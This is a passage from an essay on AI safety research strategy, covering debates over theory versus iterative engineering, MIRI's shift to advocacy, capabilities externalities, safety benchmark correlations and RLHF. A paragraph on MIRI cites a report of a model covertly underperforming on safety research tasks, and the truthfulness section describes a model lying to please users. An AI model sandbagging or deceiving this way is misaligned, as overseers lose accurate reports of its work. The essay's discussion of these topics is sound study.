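In the second post, Hendrycks and Woodside drew their main lesson about theory from computer vision. In the 1980s many researchers treated vision as applied mathematics, and clever people worked on it for years without solving it. Deep learning eventually did much better. They compared the mathematical approach to studying differential geometry in order to build a mail delivery robot. They described deep learning as mostly an engineering science, in which people tinker until something works and explain it later, if at all.

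They also warned that new methods regularly replace old ones. Almost no language processing work from before BERT, a 2018 Google model, was still relevant by 2022. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a lasting technique, but could have built datasets or trained students who later became professors.

A commenter replied that theory had already predicted failures that later appeared in real systems, including attacks on image classifiers. The commenter said that deep learning had produced more capable systems than theory had, and that safety might require giving up some capability. The commenter added that plenty of people were already doing iterative engineering, so extra work on theory would help more.

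Woodside largely accepted the logic that if iterative engineering could never make AI safe, researchers should work on theory, even though theory's record in deep learning gave a strong reason to expect it to fail too. But Woodside did not believe the premise. The disagreement is therefore about whether iteration is enough, which evidence about the weakness of theory cannot settle. The history of computer vision shows how quickly a field can improve once it has a good measure of success, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers that nobody can yet measure.

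### Indirect causes and mixed portfolios

In the third post, Hendrycks and Woodside criticized the demand that every project come with a short causal story about how it would prevent extinction. Safety engineers in other industries had mostly stopped looking for the single root cause of an accident and instead looked for contributing factors, such as poor incentives and time pressure, that make many different accidents more likely. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised several high-risk industries, considered safety culture the most important factor to fix. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that many ML researchers rolled their eyes when anyone mentioned alignment, which they considered a hazard in itself. They hoped that prizes and well-defined problems would change this attitude and attract recruits, but acknowledged that indirect projects can easily drift from their purpose.

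They also argued that the field should diversify its research, as investors diversify their holdings. Individuals could specialise, but in their view the community had been wrong to put so much of its early effort into reinforcement learning.

A commenter who worked on interpretability thought the comparison with finance was mistaken. Investors accept a lower average return to reduce variance, but people trying to prevent extinction should want the largest expected reduction in risk, whatever the variance. The commenter still leaned towards a mixed portfolio, because trying several approaches shows which ones are promising.

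The commenter was right about variance, but a portfolio can also raise the chance of success. Suppose 100 researchers working on approach A would have a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If returns diminish, 50 of them might have a 14% chance, and the other 50 might have an 11% chance with a weaker approach, B. If the two are independent, there is about a 23% chance that at least one succeeds. But if neither approach can work with fewer than 80 people, splitting the group leaves no chance of success. The commenter also raised this possibility, suggesting that alignment research might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature.

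Soares also wanted a portfolio. He wrote that a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, pursued by two hundred people, might persuade him that the odds were favourable, even if he doubted each one. But he wanted them to address the sharp left turn, and by his count at least nine of the approaches he reviewed assumed it away or tried to avoid it. This points to a weakness in the microcosm portfolio. Its projects look diverse, but many could fail together if lessons from weaker systems don't carry over to stronger ones.

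### Steinhardt's middle position

Jacob Steinhardt, Hendrycks's former adviser, took a position between the two sides in a 2022 series of posts called "More Is Different for AI". He contrasted an "Engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a "Philosophy" approach, which reasons about very advanced AI through thought experiments. Steinhardt mostly favored the Engineering approach at first but came to believe that most ML researchers seriously underrated the Philosophy approach.

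The history of machine learning had changed Steinhardt's mind. Larger systems had repeatedly behaved in ways that were hard to predict from smaller ones, so an engineer who takes past trends seriously should expect more surprises. Some failures might first appear in future systems and develop too quickly for researchers to wait until they see them. Steinhardt therefore wanted to use thought experiments as a third guide to future AI, alongside existing systems and human beings. He disagreed with the philosophers about empirical experiments, because he thought that well-chosen findings about current models generalise "surprisingly far".

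Combining the two approaches is more convincing than relying on either alone, although Steinhardt admitted that this supplies no single good method. Researchers would use thought experiments to suggest what to look for, and experiments to find out how much of it is there. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, however, the most important findings will not generalise to more capable systems.

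### MIRI's turn to public advocacy

MIRI lost confidence in technical research. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it focused on agent foundations from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed". After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI decided in 2023 to prioritise policy and communications, because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and because the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky and Soares now believed that people should not attempt alignment until they had found ways to make themselves more intelligent.

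One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. Thiergart thought MIRI's advantage lay in research and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers, who could help regulators write safety standards and persuade AI companies with technical evidence. This was close to what Hendrycks had recommended. A reader of the update objected instead that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Slow progress by a few like-minded people is weak evidence that a problem is hopeless. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it.

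At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. A year later, MIRI (2025) described its communications and governance teams' work to stop the race to superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the governance team had drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. In October 2026, MIRI updated a policy memo on China's willingness to cooperate on AI.

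MIRI's change of strategy is no evidence that iteration works. Hendrycks and Woodside had said that the mathematical work was making little progress, and MIRI did come to agree that its research would not be ready in time, but it reached the same verdict on the empirical research they favoured. The change also fits Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. MIRI now campaigns for something close to such a stop. Each side can also use OpenAI's "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026). Hendrycks and Woodside can point out that ordinary experiments exposed a model that quietly did worse work on some safety research, and MIRI can point out that an earlier, weaker model had shown almost no sign of the problem.

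## Can safety research avoid making AI more capable?

Researchers who experiment on today's AI systems to make them safer may find a way to make them better at everything, and so bring dangerous AI closer. Purely mathematical research mostly avoids this side effect, which Hendrycks and Woodside called a capabilities externality. Keeping it small was one of the three pillars of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, along with learning from how the ML community does research and paying attention to incentives and safety culture.

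In their fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that anyone who claims to have improved safety should also measure the effect on general capabilities, rather than rely on intuition, and show that the balance has shifted towards safety. Their list of general capabilities leaves out specialised skills such as climate modelling, but includes prediction, classification, reasoning, planning, efficiency, doing research and carrying out clear instructions. It also includes helpfulness, so much of what AI companies call alignment counts as capability. They did not want researchers to make models less capable, since companies would then be less likely to use the results.

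### Lifting the trend line

Their main example comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a classifier's accuracy is the share it labels correctly. Anomaly detection means noticing inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph that fits none of the categories. Researchers often measure it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary image. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

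Hendrycks and Woodside plotted various methods and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to detect anomalies better. A researcher could therefore report progress on safety just by building a better classifier. But the trend line reaches only about 88% AUROC at perfect accuracy. If the trend held that far, a classifier that never mislabelled a photograph would still give the ordinary image a higher anomaly score in about 12 of every 100 random pairs of one ordinary and one anomalous image.

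Suppose, for illustration, that AUROC rises along a line by half a point for each point of accuracy, and that a classifier with 76% accuracy has an AUROC of 76%. A method that raises accuracy to 80% and AUROC to 78% has only moved along the line. A method that leaves accuracy at 76% and raises AUROC to 82% has moved six points above it, which is what Hendrycks and Woodside meant by safety progress.

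The rule is less clear for a method that raises accuracy to 80% and AUROC to 84%, which also lands six points above the line but makes the classifier more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that such capability gains might be worth allowing if safety research ever became impossible without them. They objected to people spending years on general capabilities before starting on a safety problem, because plenty of problems needed no such preparation. They wrote that almost no paper on adversarial robustness had improved accuracy, and that anomaly detection researchers often worked with a fixed model.

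### Truthfulness, preferences and ethics

Some safety goals, such as truthfulness, combine safety with capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside split truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (reporting beliefs with the right confidence), and honesty (reporting beliefs as the model internally represents them). A model that represents Toronto as the capital of Canada and answers "Toronto" is honest but inaccurate, while one that has the right answer but gives "Toronto" to please the user is dishonest. Hendrycks and Woodside counted calibration and honesty as safety goals and accuracy as a capability, because a maximally truth-seeking model would be a general research machine.

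They made a similar objection to learning human preferences, as reward models do. People prefer smarter models. A model trained on people's comparisons of summaries mostly learns to write better summaries and learns little about human values. Preferences can also be inconsistent or badly thought out, and may be a poor guide in the unfamiliar world that very capable AI would create.

Hendrycks and Woodside preferred machine ethics, which would teach models about wellbeing, promises, fairness and the wrongness of lying. They expected it to have fewer side effects on capabilities because ethical theories contain little information about how to perform ordinary tasks. One goal was a "moral parliament", in which a model would weigh the ethical beliefs of several groups and ask people for help when it was unsure. But they thought machine ethics research could also make AI more capable. An AI that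 judges actions by their consequences needs to predict those consequences, and improving its predictions would mean building a better general model of the world.

Hendrycks and Woodside saw another case of asymptotic reasoning in the possible objection that a sufficiently intelligent AI will understand ethics without help. An AI's understanding of ethics might still fail in new situations, or when another AI searches for its mistakes.

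### Testing the safety benchmarks

Two years later, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely scores on existing safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title refers to presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else. Hendrycks supplied the idea and was the last-named author. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, so it reached the ML community directly.

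They collected the scores of 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to weight the benchmarks so that the models' weighted totals varied as much as possible. A model's capabilities score is the sum of B_ij × w_j over all the benchmarks, where B_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and w_j is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.

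Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order. The researchers called any correlation below 40% low. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

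| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Winning users' votes against other chatbots | LMSYS Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
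| Behaving well in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The results support Hendrycks and Woodside's view of preferences but raise doubts about their view of ethics. ETHICS, which Hendrycks helped to create, correlates with capability more strongly than either preference benchmark. MACHIAVELLI, another benchmark from his group, does not, perhaps because it tests what models do, while ETHICS tests what they can recognise. Results for adversarial robustness were also mixed. Among image classifiers, the correlation was 97.9% for photographs that happen to be confusing and −41.8% for photographs that an attacker has altered.

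Whether a calibration score tracks accuracy depends on the measure. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what happened. Suppose one model always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Another always states 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is better, at 0.10, because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score in chat models, against 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. These results fit the 2022 split of truthfulness, which separated accuracy from calibration.

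These correlations show that more capable models score better on ETHICS, but they do not measure capabilities externalities, because they leave open whether teaching a model ethics makes it more capable. They are more useful for guessing which problems will shrink as companies build larger models. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post that Hendrycks co-wrote, advised safety researchers to concentrate on the problems that larger models do not solve.

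One reader of the post objected that a correlation across existing models partly reflects how those models happened to be developed. Newer models may be both more capable and safer because their makers could draw on more safety research. If companies started removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would turn positive without any change to the benchmark. A researcher could also lower a correlation by choosing which models to include. The post's lead author agreed that the figures did not show causes and might change, but thought they were a practical place to start. The lead author also wanted training methods that would make every safety property improve with capability. If researchers found such methods, safety benchmarks would correlate highly with capability because the research had worked, so a high correlation alone cannot prove safetywashing.

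### Newer tests of the benchmarks

Later work supports the concern but suggests that the measurements are less reliable than they seemed. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more strongly linked to capability benchmarks than to others on the same safety topic, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour.

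One question in BBQ, a benchmark for bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting a version of BBQ as a safety measure. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result companies reported when they released a model.

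They also found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared topic did. A benchmark's correlation with capability can therefore be low just because another language model grades the answers, even if the benchmark doesn't isolate anything about safety. Ren and colleagues had warned that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality.

Small samples can also make these correlations unreliable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe. The correlation between clearing harmless records and general knowledge was 0.85 with their first nine models but 0.16 with 20. A different measure from the same benchmark, which also credits catching unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71. *Safetywashing* used 26 chat models,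 so its highest correlations are probably sound, but I would not put much weight on whether a benchmark falls just above or just below the 40% cutoff.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty: measuring a model alone cannot fully separate safety from capability, because safety depends partly on who uses the model and how. Knowledge of chemistry that helps a model tutor students can also help someone make a weapon.

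### Was training from human feedback worth it?

AI companies adopted the preference learning that Hendrycks and Woodside distrusted. One form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train chatbots. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in 2023. Like Hendrycks, he favored experiments, and he wanted researchers to "solve real problems one at a time". He argued that nobody could find out how the basic method failed or test improvements to it until someone had built it. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

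Christiano also thought that avoiding RLHF could backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more abrupt when they caught up. He expected most useful safety research to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so he saw less value in slowing the development of earlier ones.

A commenter replied that ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, differed from the earlier GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF. Christiano thought the free chat interface and two years of unnoticed progress mattered more. He also thought that training on good example conversations would have had a similar effect, and that someone else would have used RLHF anyway. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release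 AGI would arrive one to four weeks later, while the commenter estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

Both ranges are guesses. Christiano's argument that others would soon have developed RLHF is plausible, but it reduces the benefit of his work as well as the harm, since safety researchers would soon have had the method without him. He conceded that some of the more ambitious methods he had hoped to build on RLHF needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, and that researchers could therefore have waited.

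ChatGPT also bears on the objection, which Hendrycks and Woodside had considered in 2022, that safer products sell better and so speed up the race. They thought this effect was very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. They added that people who refused to accept any acceleration would have to stop discussing existential risk, since even that might attract investors. But UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. If training it to behave acceptably did much to make it sellable, the commercial effect of safety work is not always small.

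Another commenter asked how anyone could follow the rule while Google competed with Facebook and the United States with China, since a company that spent more on safety would fall behind. The rule is easier to follow than that because it applies only to safety research, so a company's other teams can still improve its models. A company that makes a model safer without making it worse need not fall behind. But the rule doesn't slow the company's rivals, and nobody enforces it. Ren and colleagues pointed out that companies and grant applicants gain by describing ordinary improvements as safety work.

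### Hendrycks's capability benchmarks

Hendrycks has contributed to AI capabilities himself. In the first week of his first internship, he came up with GELU, a mathematical function now common in leading language models, as he explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks* (2024). He wanted to show that he could do ordinary research before he turned to safety.

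His benchmarks came later. MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, grew out of his search for harder ethics questions, which led him to law exams. MATH has 12,500 competition problems. He also helped organise *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan, Gatti and colleagues, a collection of very hard academic questions. He is the last-named author of *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects.

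The case for such benchmarks is that governments and the public need to know what AI can do. In the forum thread *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain...*, defenders argued that laws need measurable thresholds. They also argued that AI companies already have private tests, so public ones mainly help everyone else. The person who started the thread thought a test of how well AI does machine learning research would be most valuable to someone trying to automate that research.

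A commenter on *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV* (2026) doubts that any test result would alarm the public, and expects benchmarks to give companies a target, a measuring tool and a way to attract investors. In *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, Holly Elmore makes a similar complaint about a new benchmark, saying that no scientific result will replace advocacy. Jim Babcock replies that experts also need such tests to follow what is happening.

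In a 2024 post, Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguished "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether AI has reached some threshold, from "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which researchers try to improve on. But a benchmark's creators cannot control how others use it. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that MMLU would eventually "cease to be a guide for frontier development", which implies that developers had been using it as one.

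He also said that computing power and data explain most progress in AI. If that is right, one more exam probably does little to advance capabilities, but the same is true of most safety research, so there is less reason to screen it for capabilities externalities. MATH is harder to excuse this way because it supplied data, in the form of 7,500 training examples that Hendrycks believed AI companies used to train their models. He estimated that collecting a similar set would have cost a company several million dollars.
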